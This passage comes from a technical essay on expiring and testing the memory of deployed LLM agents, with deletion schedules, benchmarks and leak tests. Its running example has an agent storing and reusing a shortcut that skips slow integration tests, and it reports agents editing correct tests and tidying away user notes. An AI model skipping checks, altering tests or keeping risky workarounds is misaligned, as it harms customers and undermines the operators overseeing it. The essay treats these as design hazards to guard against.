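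Deleting rarely retrieved records shrank the memory by 60% to 85% and never lowered the score by more than 1.5 points. This is limited support for deleting records after a period without use, because the score counts every task the same. If one task in a hundred depends on a rare record, losing all such records lowers accuracy by at most one point, even if mistakes on those tasks do the most damage. Xiong and colleagues also tested a changing workload, with three groups of tasks one after another, but no group came back, so the test couldn't show the effect of forgetting an earlier one.

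Anyone who copies the combined rule should check how it joins the two tests. The printed formula deletes a record only if it fails both, which would leave more records than either rule alone. But the reported memories are smaller than with either rule alone, so the experiment seems to have deleted records that failed at least one test.

*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for deleting unused lessons. Its agent attempted the same task, such as a machine-learning competition, 50 or 100 times and received a score after each attempt. The agent saved written lessons in a library and chose which to use next. Deleting every lesson it had not chosen for five attempts in a row improved results by 4.1% on average compared with leaving the library alone. Deletion helped in all six combinations of model and benchmark. Turning proven lessons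 into standing rules improved results by 3.0%, and merging similar lessons improved them by 2.2%.

However, the library started empty for each task, so no lesson had to wait months for a rare event. A lesson unused for five attempts was probably about an approach the agent had abandoned. The rule is also severe, because with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol the agent chose only 0.5 to 0.6 lessons per attempt. That is about three every five attempts, so the library could hold at most about three lessons besides the newest. About three-quarters of the lessons that GPT-6 Sol chose protected a working solution or helped to avoid a known failure. If strong models use their memory mostly for warnings, a rule that deletes warnings harms them more.

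*Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Reddy, 2026) found little difference between deletion rules on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. In one run of 100 tasks, the agent solved 88 without memory and 99 when it kept everything. With memory limited to 50 entries, it solved 96 whether it deleted entries at random, by least recent use, or by a forgetting curve, and 94 when it deleted the least often used. ALFWorld repeats a few types of task, so when a rule deletes one entry, a similar one usually remains, but a warning about a rare failure may be the only entry of its kind.

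Reddy then added three fake failed attempts for every real entry. Under a rule that drops the oldest entry first, the share of retrieved entries that were relevant fell from 15.8% to 3.8%. Under a score that rewards success, specific content and frequent use, the share barely changed, from 16.9% to 16.6%. But the measure counts only successful attempts as relevant, and failed attempts score lower, so in a store of lessons this method might first delete the failures that serve as warnings.

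In *AdMem*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on 707 varied tasks. It solved 388 without memory, 312 with AWM, which never removes a stored routine, and 441 with AdMem. Before each action, the AdMem agent states what it expects to happen. A second model then checks the result and scores the memory entries the agent retrieved. AdMem eventually removes entries that the agent stops retrieving.

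The gain can't all come from forgetting. An entry can be removed only after 500 rounds of retrieval, and in the three domains with 20 tasks the agent took at most 600 steps in the environment. In one of these domains, an agent with the scored memory but without AdMem's planning tools solved 4 to 6 of the 20 tasks, while an agent with no memory solved 8.

*Dynamic Skill Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the effect of how many lessons are deleted from the effect of which ones are deleted. Its system estimates how much each lesson still contributes and retires those that add little. It reached 87.5% on ALFWorld, compared with 73.4% without retirement. When the library was instead held at 38 lessons by dropping the least recently used, the system reached 75.6%, so deletion by last use recovered little of the benefit. The model was also training during this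 experiment and could absorb lessons into its weights. The deployment agent's weights don't change, so it has less reason to retire a lesson.

### Longer lifetimes and exemptions

The simplest protection is to give lessons about serious failures a longer lifetime. The earlier limit for unchecked entries, L × ln(1 + B/C), can be used to estimate how long. The limit is short for a server address but longer for a warning, which usually does more good when it is right than harm when it is wrong. Suppose the migration lesson saves eight hours of outage if it is right and wastes 15 minutes on needless care if it is out of date. Then B/C is 32, and the limit is 3.5 times the lesson's average life. If such lessons stay true for two years on average, the agent should keep following this one for about seven years.

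An agent that rates the failure behind each of its lessons may rate them all as serious, so the rating should come from outside the agent, for example from an incident report or the hours of downtime. Near misses cause no downtime, so a person has to rate those.

Another option is to count opportunities to use a lesson instead of days. The migration lesson could expire after ten releases that change the database structure and show no benefit from it, however many months that takes. AdMem's 500 rounds are a crude version of this, because they count every retrieval, not just those where the lesson applies. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly protects new lessons until there is enough evidence to judge them. The drawback is that each lesson needs a description of when it applies, in terms that software can recognise.

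A person can also exempt a lesson from deletion after reading it. If an agent writes five lessons a day and each takes two minutes to review, the reviews add up to about an hour a week. Reviewing only the lessons written after an incident takes much less time.

Permanent exemption can also do harm, because lessons that once helped can begin to interfere with the agent's work. *SkillForge* (2026) calls this "delayed obsolescence" and reports that the agent most often kept following a fixed procedure that no longer suited the task. An exemption should therefore prevent automatic deletion but still set a date for the next review. Reviewers will also miss some harmful entries, since the strategies that made Shao and colleagues' coding agent less safe came from ordinary bug fixes.

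### Merging lessons without losing their conditions

Consolidation can keep a rule and drop the events behind it, which saves space and removes details the agent doesn't need. But the model may also drop the conditions under which the rule holds.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles it had already solved without memory. The model wrote lessons from the correct solutions and updated them after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the puzzles. When it instead wrote the lessons from all the puzzles in one pass, it still solved every one.

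In a longer test, Zhang and colleagues changed one part of the updating at a time.

| How the model updated its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only added lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons, but never rewrote one | 64.0% |
| Only added lessons, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Kept the original solutions and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

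Rewriting did the most damage, while deletion helped. When the model rewrote lessons, it merged experiences that didn't belong together and dropped the conditions under which the lessons applied. In ALFWorld, for example, a lesson about putting an object away misled the agent when it had to clean the object first. Tam and colleagues also attribute the small gain from merging partly to lost conditions. FadeMem, which also merges entries, lost about 18% of the critical facts in its own 30-day test.

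Memory eventually harms stronger models too, though it takes longer. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory. With full control over its own memory, it peaked at 80% and fell to 68% after 400 steps.

Original records work better for puzzles, because an exact solution is more useful than a summary. But the deployment agent's logs are long and may contain passwords or notes on audits. A reasonable compromise is to write each lesson once, without rewording it later, and keep the original log in an archive that reviewers can read but the agent can't.

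*Use and Disuse* (2026) applies part of this idea in its instructions to the model. At each consolidation, the model retells the story in less detail but keeps the knowledge it has already extracted, including all identifying details. Later statements can revise that knowledge, but the model doesn't reconsider whether it is worth keeping, so an error in the first extraction can last as long as a good lesson.

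### Amazon's nightly workflow

The nightly job in the AWS article that HKU SPACE reposted is a sample workflow for AgentCore Memory. At 2 a.m. UTC, after deleting records more than 90 days old, it scores the rest with

0.4 × exp(−λa) + 0.35 × exp(−λu) + 0.25 × min(n/50, 1),

where a is the record's age in days, u is the number of days since the last access and n is the number of accesses. Records that score below 0.3 go to a language model in batches of ten, and one merged record replaces each batch. Finally the workflow publishes counts and saves a report of the run. For 1,000 records, the model calls cost one or two cents a night.

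The operator sets the decay rate λ through a setting called pruneDays, roughly the number of days an unread record should take to fall below the threshold. The default is 45, which gives λ = 0.0268. But an unread record starts at 0.75 instead of 1, so it reaches the 0.3 threshold after about 34 days.

The order of the steps works badly for lessons because, with the default settings, the workflow deletes the most-used ones and keeps summaries of the least-used. If the agent reads a lesson every week, its score stays above 0.3, so the workflow never consolidates it and deletes it after 90 days. If nobody reads a lesson, the model summarizes it after 34 days in a new record with a new creation date. If nobody reads the summary either, the model rewrites it about every 34 days. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of repeated rewriting damages lessons.

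The sample applies one lifetime setting to all records, so an operator should set a separate lifetime for each type before using the workflow. The suggested pruneDays of 180 for a legal adviser also requires a longer lifetime, because the workflow deletes an unread record after 90 days, and the record would take 137 days to reach the threshold.

Access counts need checking too, because the workflow counts only one type of request in AWS's activity logs, GetMemoryRecord. If the agent finds its lessons through another type of request, the workflow may treat well-used lessons as unread.

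The sample offers some protection by keeping the originals if the model call fails and by having the model rate its confidence in each summary, so that people can review the doubtful ones. The article also suggests archiving originals when mistakes would have serious consequences. Archiving them should be the default for lessons about rare, serious failures.

### Turning a lesson into a test or a standing rule

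Some lessons don't need to stay in the memory store because engineers can build them into tools. For example, they can change the release script so it doesn't start new code until the migration has finished. The agent then doesn't have to find the lesson or decide to follow it, and other agents that use the script benefit too.

The survival calculation shows when a check is worth writing. If the agent needs the lesson every 120 days and each outage wastes eight hours, a 28-day rule wastes about 19 hours a year. A check that takes an engineer two hours to write saves that much time in under six weeks on average. The check is useful even if the agent keeps the lesson, because a search may not return it.

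A script can enforce only what a program can check, and somebody has to update it when the release process changes. The agent also must not be able to edit the script, because agents readily changed correct tests in the experiments by Liang and colleagues.

If a lesson requires judgement, the operator can put it in the standing instructions that go into every prompt. Tam and colleagues did this only for lessons that had contributed to at least one improvement. Promoting lessons this way helped less than deleting lessons, because some rules stayed in force after the solution had changed and they no longer applied. Each standing rule also takes up room in every session, even when it is irrelevant. The operator should therefore promote only a few lessons, where a mistake would be serious and hard for a program to detect, and review them when the process changes.

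### When a lesson is also a workaround

Suppose that on 27 March the agent skips the slow integration tests again, and release 4.4 charges some customers twice. The agent adds a warning to its entry of 13 March, which now reads: "If the integration tests time out, rerun them without the slow ones. The release then goes through. Warning: release 4.4 charged customers twice, and the slow tests would have caught it." Because the entry contains both the shortcut and the warning, deleting it to remove the shortcut would also remove the warning.

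The operator can replace the entry with a warning that leaves out how to skip the tests: "Do not release until the slow integration tests have run to the end and passed. They catch double charges, which release 4.4 caused. If they time out, ask Dana." The warning still gives the agent the reason for the rule and a safe alternative. The agent doesn't need the method to follow the rule, and having it would mainly help the agent repeat the mistake. If the method took hours to find, removing it also means the agent would take longer to relearn the risky strategy.

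Leaving out the method helps little here, because the warning implies that somebody released without the slow tests, and an agent with access to the test command can probably work out how within a minute. It helps more when the method is hard to guess, such as an unusual series of requests that gets around a permission check.

Leaving out the method can also make a warning too vague. An agent told only not to bypass the tests may not realise that marking timed-out tests as passed has the same effect. A ban on partial test runs would be too broad, because it would stop harmless work on a development copy. It is safer to state the required result, as in "run to the end and passed".

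Automatic shortening is a poor way to separate the shortcut from the warning. *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* describes a system that reduces old entries in stages, from a full record to a summary, then a gist, and finally a marker that a memory existed. Because the system shortens by age and score, the gist could keep the shortcut and lose the warning, and the marker contains too little to act on. A person should write the replacement for an entry that contains both.

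The replacement should also be written in complete sentences rather than made by cutting words from the old entry. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) tested deleting text from coding agents' prompts during a task. When the software removed half of the tool output in fragments, 67 runs of one agent got stuck in loops, and the agent sometimes mistook the gaps for damaged files. When it removed whole turns and left a notice in their place, eight runs got stuck. A gap in a stored entry may have less effect than one in a running task, but writing a clear replacement takes little extra work.

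The agent may later save the method again. *SELM* (2026) moves retired lessons to a "graveyard" and blocks their return under the same identity, though an agent could save the method under a new name. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management* rejects new lessons that resemble any it has removed as harmful. That filter might also reject the warning because it concerns the same tests, so the operator should save the warning before adding the method to the blocked list.

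The people who run the system still need the method to close the gap. They can keep it in an incident record that the agent can't read, for as long as the investigation requires. Once the release script blocks any release that hasn't passed the slow tests, the agent no longer needs the warning. If Dana decides instead that skipping the tests is acceptable for changes to page text, the method becomes a grant limited to those changes and should expire as other grants do.

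## A complete schedule, and how to test it

The table below gives one schedule for the deployment agent's whole memory store. The software writes all the dates, because an agent that could set them could postpone an entry's expiry.

| Kind of entry | Clock starts | Does use restart it? | Maximum age | Exemption | At expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment fact | Last check against the source. After 6 days the agent must check again, or before every use if the check takes seconds | No, only a successful check does | 180 days | None | The agent rereads the source and writes a new entry |
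| Grant | Day the approver gave it | No | 28 days or 10 uses. For costly actions, one use | None | The agent asks, and a yes starts a new grant |
| Prohibition | None | No | None | All are exempt, and the issuer reviews them every 180 days | It ends only when the issuer lifts it or an end date they gave passes |
| Record of its own action | Creation | No | 14 days | A person may extend it until the job is finished | Reviewers keep a copy for a year |
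| Strategy | Creation | No | 21 days | A person may approve it for 180 days | People decide whether to build it into a script |
| Lesson | Last use. It expires after 280 idle days | Yes, up to the maximum age | 500 days | Lessons from serious failures, with a yearly review | A person sees it on a weekly list |

Every search filters out expired entries by date. Their text then stays for 90 days in an archive that the agent can't read, so that the operator can undo mistakes and run tests. Text that a user has asked to erase skips the archive. Entries stored before the schedule took effect need a separate clean-up, because a new default may not apply to them.

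Age limits act too late for some entries, so a person must approve two kinds before they enter the store: notes about audits or monitoring, and strategies that involve a test, an approval or a limit. A word filter can pick out most of them, though it will miss some. The agent shouldn't label its own entries, since a shortcut labelled as a lesson could last 500 days instead of 21. An entry that contains both a warning and a method counts as a strategy until somebody separates the two.

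### Where the numbers come from

| Number | Reason | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 6 days unchecked | A fact that lasts 60 days on average, where an error does nine times as much harm as a correct entry does good | Calculated, from an estimated average life |
| 180 days for facts | By then 95% of such facts have changed | Judgement on where to stop |
| 28 days for grants | The formula gives 29 days for weekly restarts of a test server, if asking takes one minute, a wrong restart wastes three and Dana's view changes every 180 days | Calculated, from guessed costs |
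| 10 uses | Limits a fast agent | Judgement |
| One use for costly actions | The formula gave two days for the payment service, less than the time between restarts | Calculated |
| 180-day review of prohibitions | Two requests a year take little of the issuer's time | Judgement |
| 14 days for its own actions | Long enough to follow up a rollback, and shorter than the 30 days between safety audits | Judgement |
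| 21 days for strategies | If relearning takes 200 days, the agent knows the strategy less than 10% of the time | Calculated, from a guessed relearning time |
| 280 idle days for lessons | A lesson needed every 120 days on average has a 90% chance of surviving to its next use | Calculated |
| 500 days for lessons | A lesson that stays true for two years on average, where an error costs as much as a correct lesson saves | Calculated, from a guessed average life |

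The 21-day expiry is the weakest number in the schedule. If the agent can relearn an expired strategy in a week, it still has the strategy 75% of the time, so the operator has to remove the reason for using it.

Revocations need their own expiry date. If the reviewers' log lasts 365 days and backups last another 30, a copy of an old grant can remain for 395 days, so the software should keep each revocation for at least 400 days.

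### Six entries over 90 days

The next table follows one entry of each kind, counting days from when the agent wrote it. The grant is a new example where Dana lets the agent restart the test servers. The table assumes that the word filter caught the sentence about the nightly audit but missed the shortcut for slow tests.

| Entry | Day 7 | Day 30 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact, 2 March: staging runs on db-2 | db-2, checked that day | db-5, checked on 30 March | db-5, to be checked before use |
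| Grant, 3 March: the agent may restart the test servers | The grant | Nothing, unless Dana renewed it | Nothing, unless Dana renewed it |
| Prohibition, 17 March: no payment restarts during quarter-end billing | Full text | Full text | Full text |
| Own action, 11 March: rolled back release 4.2 | The rollback, without the sentence on the audit | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strategy, 13 March: rerun the tests without the slow ones | The method | Only the warning that replaced it | Only the warning |
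| Lesson, 24 March: run the migration first | Full text | Full text | Full text |

The first row depends on the check before use and on an up-to-date configuration file. Staging moved on 20 March, and the agent found the new address in the file ten days later, when it next needed it.

A uniform 90-day limit would be dangerous. For example, it would have removed Dana's prohibition on 15 June, two weeks before the next quarter-end billing.

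The strategy would have expired on 3 April, but the agent used it on 27 March, day 14, and release 4.4 charged customers twice. The age limit did not prevent this. Only the approval step could have, but the filter missed the entry.

### Planting entries and advancing the clock

An operator can test whether expired text still reaches the agent by planting marked entries in a copy of the store, letting them expire and then searching for them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues planted random codes such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829 in old conversations for *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026). A model can't guess such a code or know it from training, so any reply that contains it must have drawn on the memory store. When they deleted only the original text, they could still recover about 20% of the codes from summaries. In a test of 50 conversation histories, rewriting the summaries,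 deleting them or blanking out the codes in them each reduced this to zero.

Random codes are easy to search for, but they make the test too lenient. Before any deletion, an attacker could extract 73% of the codes from raw conversations with Google's Gemma 3 12B, but 29% when the system stored only key facts. The summariser had dropped most of the codes as unimportant, though it would probably keep a server address. The operator should therefore also plant ordinary-looking false facts, such as an invented server name, and look for paraphrases of them.

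A deleted fact may also survive in pieces. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) removed every complete copy of a secret but left its three parts in separate records, along with a public rule for joining them. Three models rebuilt the secret in 62% to 99% of cases. A similar test for the deployment agent would be to store two audit dates, delete the note that states the interval between audits, and ask when the next audit is due.

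Each planted entry needs three runs:

- one with the entry still in the store;
- one after it has expired;
- one in which the agent never had it.

The third run rules out guessing. In the main test by Saleh and colleagues, one question recovered the deleted secret in about two thirds of cases, and never from an agent that hadn't seen it. That rate is close to a worst case because the summary in that test copied the original records. The first run shows whether the system could use the entry before deletion. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) gives an example in which the right answer was 38 but the agent said 37 even with the record present, so its wrong answer after deletion was not evidence of forgetting. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* builds this control into its scoring by giving no credit for forgetting something the system never stored.

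The operator can then set the copy's clock to just before and just after each limit, and to days 7, 30 and 90. If a hosted service doesn't allow this, the operator can shorten the limits from days to hours for the test. Bhandari and colleagues queried the same memories at five intervals and added facts that had already expired at the two earliest. A system that treated every memory as valid scored 63.6%, but would have scored 70% without the added facts. The deployment test also needs some entries that have expired by day 7, or a system that never forgets will appear to work at first.

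At each date the operator searches the retrieval results, the summaries and the merged entries, because text written by the model makes up much of a store. In one run by Ameur and colleagues, 2,795 conversation turns produced 967 derived memories. Software can do most of the searching with a rule like Yang's, which passes a test only if the ten best results contain all the required text and none of the forbidden text. This takes little effort and is repeatable, but exact matching makes errors. A search for the forbidden "db-2" also finds "db-20", and in Yang's audit of 50 failures, 30% were scoring errors, including some of this kind. The operator should also search the agent's raw replies, because Saleh and colleagues found that a reply could contain the secret and still count as a failed attack if it was in the wrong format.

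The operator should search for a deleted entry again after the next background job and after the next merge, because the system may write it again. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) reports deleting an itinerary from a personal agent's memory and confirming that it was gone from the database. An entry reappeared after 11 idle minutes because the software could still extract it from the source conversation.

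If none of 60 planted entries leaks, the true leak rate is below about 5% with 95% confidence. That may be good enough for build tips but not for revoked permissions, which need more planted entries and a filter that the operator has tested directly.

The same run should check for over-deletion. When *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* tested the memory system LangMem with GPT-5.6 Luna, the system lost facts that nobody had asked it to delete, including a user's street address. The operator can store a prohibition, move the clock forward a year without reading it, and check that it is still there.

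### Entries kept alive only by reading

A script can plant a false server address in the agent's memory and search for it every day without checking it against a file. The address should be gone on day 181. If it remains, the searches are renewing it, perhaps through a default setting that the operator thought was off. The agent should also mention the address in a weekly report during the test, because software that saves the report as a new entry may give the address a new date.

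To test the live store, the operator can list when each entry was created, last read and last confirmed. A confirmation is a successful check, a person's approval or a renewed grant. No entry except a lesson should be past the normal limit for its kind without having been confirmed since it was written. Lessons are an exception because reading them extends their idle limit. If many of these unconfirmed lessons are read often, that is a reason to review them early, as some may be strategies mislabeled as lessons.

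### Replaying old tasks

Planted entries show only whether the schedule removes text. To test whether the agent works better or worse without that text, the operator can rerun past tasks in a test environment, once with the current store and once with the expired entries restored from the archive. The operator should record successes, time taken and unsafe actions, such as skipped tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends measuring the effect of deleted facts separately from task success, since a task can succeed while a deleted fact still shapes the answer.

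The test environment has to match today's systems. If the operator replays a March release against a March copy of the servers, db-2 is correct again and the stale entry looks useful.

*Is One Score Enough?* (2026) defines the loss on each old task as the best accuracy the agent has reached since it first did the task, minus its accuracy after a set number of further memory updates. The forgetting score is the average loss over all tasks. If an agent's success rate on a task peaked at 90% in its second week and is now 60%, its loss on that task is 0.30. Measuring accuracy after every update would take a lot of compute, so the paper uses a few checkpoints.

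The formula counts every loss as bad, including the loss of a shortcut that made releases faster by skipping tests, so the operator should report lost successes and avoided unsafe actions side by side without adding them up.

Replaying random tasks is also a poor way to find rare losses. If one task in 50 needs an expired lesson, 100 random replays will include about two such tasks. It's better to choose tasks whose topics match the expired entries, and to run each one several times because agents behave differently from run to run. The results apply only to those matching tasks, so the operator has to scale them down by how often such tasks occur to estimate the overall loss.

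### Counting wrongful deletions

Replays use past tasks, while a list of deleted memories can show what the agent is missing now. The idea of keeping such a list comes from caches, small fast stores that hold copies of data from a larger, slower one. When a cache is full, it has to evict something to make room. Some caches keep a list of the names of recently evicted items without their contents, called a ghost cache or ghost list. If a program requests an item on the list, the cache evicted it too soon.

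Megiddo and Modha (2003), in *ARC*, used ghost lists to make a cache adjust itself. Their Adaptive Replacement Cache splits its space between items requested once recently and items requested at least twice, and keeps a ghost list for each group. When a requested item is on one of the ghost lists, the cache gives that list's group more space. The increase is larger if that list is the shorter of the two. On one synthetic storage benchmark with a 4 GB cache, this method served 20% of requests from the cache, compared with 9.19% when the cache evicted whatever had gone unused longest.

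The deployment agent's ghost list would hold each deleted entry's identifier, kind, topic, deletion date and reason. The agent must not have access to the list, because a topic such as "releasing without the slow tests" hints at the deleted lesson. For entries that a user has asked to erase, the list should hold only a random identifier. The list is small, so it can cover a year. If a lesson is needed every 120 days on average, a year is long enough to catch the next need 95% of the time.

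The method needs changes for agents. Caches look items up by exact name, whereas memory searches match by similarity, and a related entry can partly replace a missing one, so the software has to match tasks to the ghost list by topic. An agent can use the list to count mistakes, but it shouldn't adopt the cache's eviction rule as well. *When Classic Cache Policies Fail* (Sun, Cao and Lam, 2026) found that standard cache rules, including Megiddo and Modha's, did no better on conversation memories than dropping the oldest item first.

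The other difference is that an agent often doesn't know that something is missing. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (Mason, 2026) describes a system that removes old file contents from a coding agent's prompt, leaves a marker naming the file, and counts a fault if the agent asks for the file again. In a replay of 1.4 million simulated removals, the fault rate was 0.0254%, or about 360 faults. But the agent could ask because it could see from the marker what was gone. An agent that has lost its migration lesson won't ask for it, so the software has to compare each new task with the ghost list.

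Mason also separates wrong removals from right ones by comparing fingerprints of the content. If the file has changed since its removal, the system removed a stale copy and did no harm. A match on the deployment agent's list needs a similar review, by a person or a replay, to determine whether the task needed the entry and whether the entry was still true and safe to use.

Suppose the software deletes 300 entries over 90 days, and 24 of them match later tasks. Nine of those are stale, six are facts the agent looks up again within seconds, five are strategies people don't want back, and four are useful lessons whose loss causes 11 hours of extra work. The wrongful deletion rate is 4 in 300, or 1.3%. The 11 hours matter more than the rate, because losing one warning can do more harm than losing a hundred build tips.

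Megiddo and Modha's cache changes its own settings after each hit. The operator could let the agent's memory system do the same for facts and minor lessons, but not for strategies, grants or records of the agent's own actions. When a search matches a deleted shortcut, that shows only that the agent had another chance to use it. Lengthening the lifetime of strategies after such matches would therefore favour risky ones, as refreshing memories on use does.

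The list also has to include deletions that the agent makes while tidying its own notes. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes an agent running on GPT-4o-mini that deleted 86 notes in a single update and kept five. The deleted notes included the only record of the user's favourite cosmetics brand, and the agent later confidently named a rival brand. An alarm for any day with far more deletions than usual would catch this kind of loss while the notes are still in the 90-day archive.

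Topic matching will miss some cases, so each month a person can sample failed tasks and search the archive for anything that would have helped.

### Scoring reliance on outdated memories

One public benchmark helps to compare memory products, though no public benchmark can test an operator's own schedule. *From Recall to Forgetting*, published in April 2026, introduced the benchmark, Memora, and a score called Forgetting-Aware Memory Accuracy (FAMA). Memora simulates ten people who talk to an assistant over a week, a month or a quarter. The quarterly histories average 1,991 sessions per person, and 37% of their memory operations change or delete something said earlier.

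Each question comes with two lists of yes-or-no criteria. One lists current information that the answer must include, and the other lists outdated information that it must leave out. Three language models judge each criterion by majority vote, and they agreed with human reviewers 88.3% of the time on a sample. The score for a question is

FAMA = max(0, P − λ × (1 − F)),

where P is the share of required items that the answer includes, F is the share of outdated items that it leaves out, and λ is the number of outdated items divided by the number of all items.

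In one of the benchmark's examples, a user adds three tasks to a to-do list and later completes two, so a correct answer names only the third. Here λ is 2/3. Under FAMA, an answer that names the third task and one finished task gets 1 − 2/3 × 1/2, or 0.67. Naming all three gets 0.33, and naming none gets 0. A later paper, *TRACE* (2026), also reports a score that pools the two lists. That score would give 0.67 to an answer that names no task, because it leaves out both finished ones.

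The table shows six memory systems, all using GPT-4o-mini to write the answers. The first number in each cell is the sum of the scores for included information on three types of question, so the maximum is 300. The second is the amount FAMA subtracts for outdated information.

| System | One week | One quarter |
|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 118.0 − 9.1 | 118.6 − 37.9 |
| LangMem | 173.0 − 23.0 | 127.4 − 43.4 |
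| Mem0 | 119.4 − 10.4 | 72.7 − 12.3 |
| MemoBase | 154.4 − 23.8 | 93.7 − 31.9 |
| MemoryOS | 155.2 − 20.6 | 99.6 − 25.0 |
| Nemori | 159.4 − 22.8 | 106.8 − 26.3 |

A-Mem's results show why the subtraction matters. A-Mem did as well after a quarter as after a week by the ordinary measure, but its penalty for outdated information quadrupled. The average penalty across the six systems rose from 18.2 to 29.5. For language models that read the conversation directly, without reasoning mode, the penalty fell from 32.6 to 17.8. The longer histories no longer fit in the prompt, so these models lost old and new information alike rather than getting better at forgetting.

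In a manual review of 75 errors, outdated memories caused 16 of the 25 errors in recommendations. Most errors in recall, and all those in reasoning, came from finding only part of the relevant information, which a stricter expiry rule would not fix.

A high score on the Memora benchmark doesn't show that a product can delete anything. Yang tested two memory systems on 150 Memora questions, using exact text matching in place of the benchmark's judges. A system with no delete function answered 60 correctly, and one built for forgetting answered 47. The system with no delete function passed none of Yang's own 385 hard deletion tests.

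For agents that act, the largest gap is that FAMA scores what an answer mentions, not what the agent does. With λ at 0.1, a release plan with nine correct items and one outdated server address scores 0.90, although the agent would run the whole test against another team's database. Like the benchmarks used to test decay, Memora leaves out changes that nobody mentions. It also has no expired permissions and no lessons that the agent needs twice a year.

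*The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) measures something closer to an agent's work, since each task ends in an action. The model does each task under four conditions: no memory, a correct entry, a stale entry, and both entries. The paper reports how often the action follows the stale value and how much accuracy the model loses compared with having no memory. These can differ widely. If two agents each follow a stale address 95% of the time, but without memory one would have found the right server in 30% of runs and the other in 90%, the stale entry lowers the second agent's accuracy far more.

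An operator can run this test on the deployment agent with one release task and the addresses db-2 and db-5. If the agent still tests against db-2 when both addresses are in its prompt, the date filter has to keep the old address out of the prompt, because the agent won't reject it by itself.
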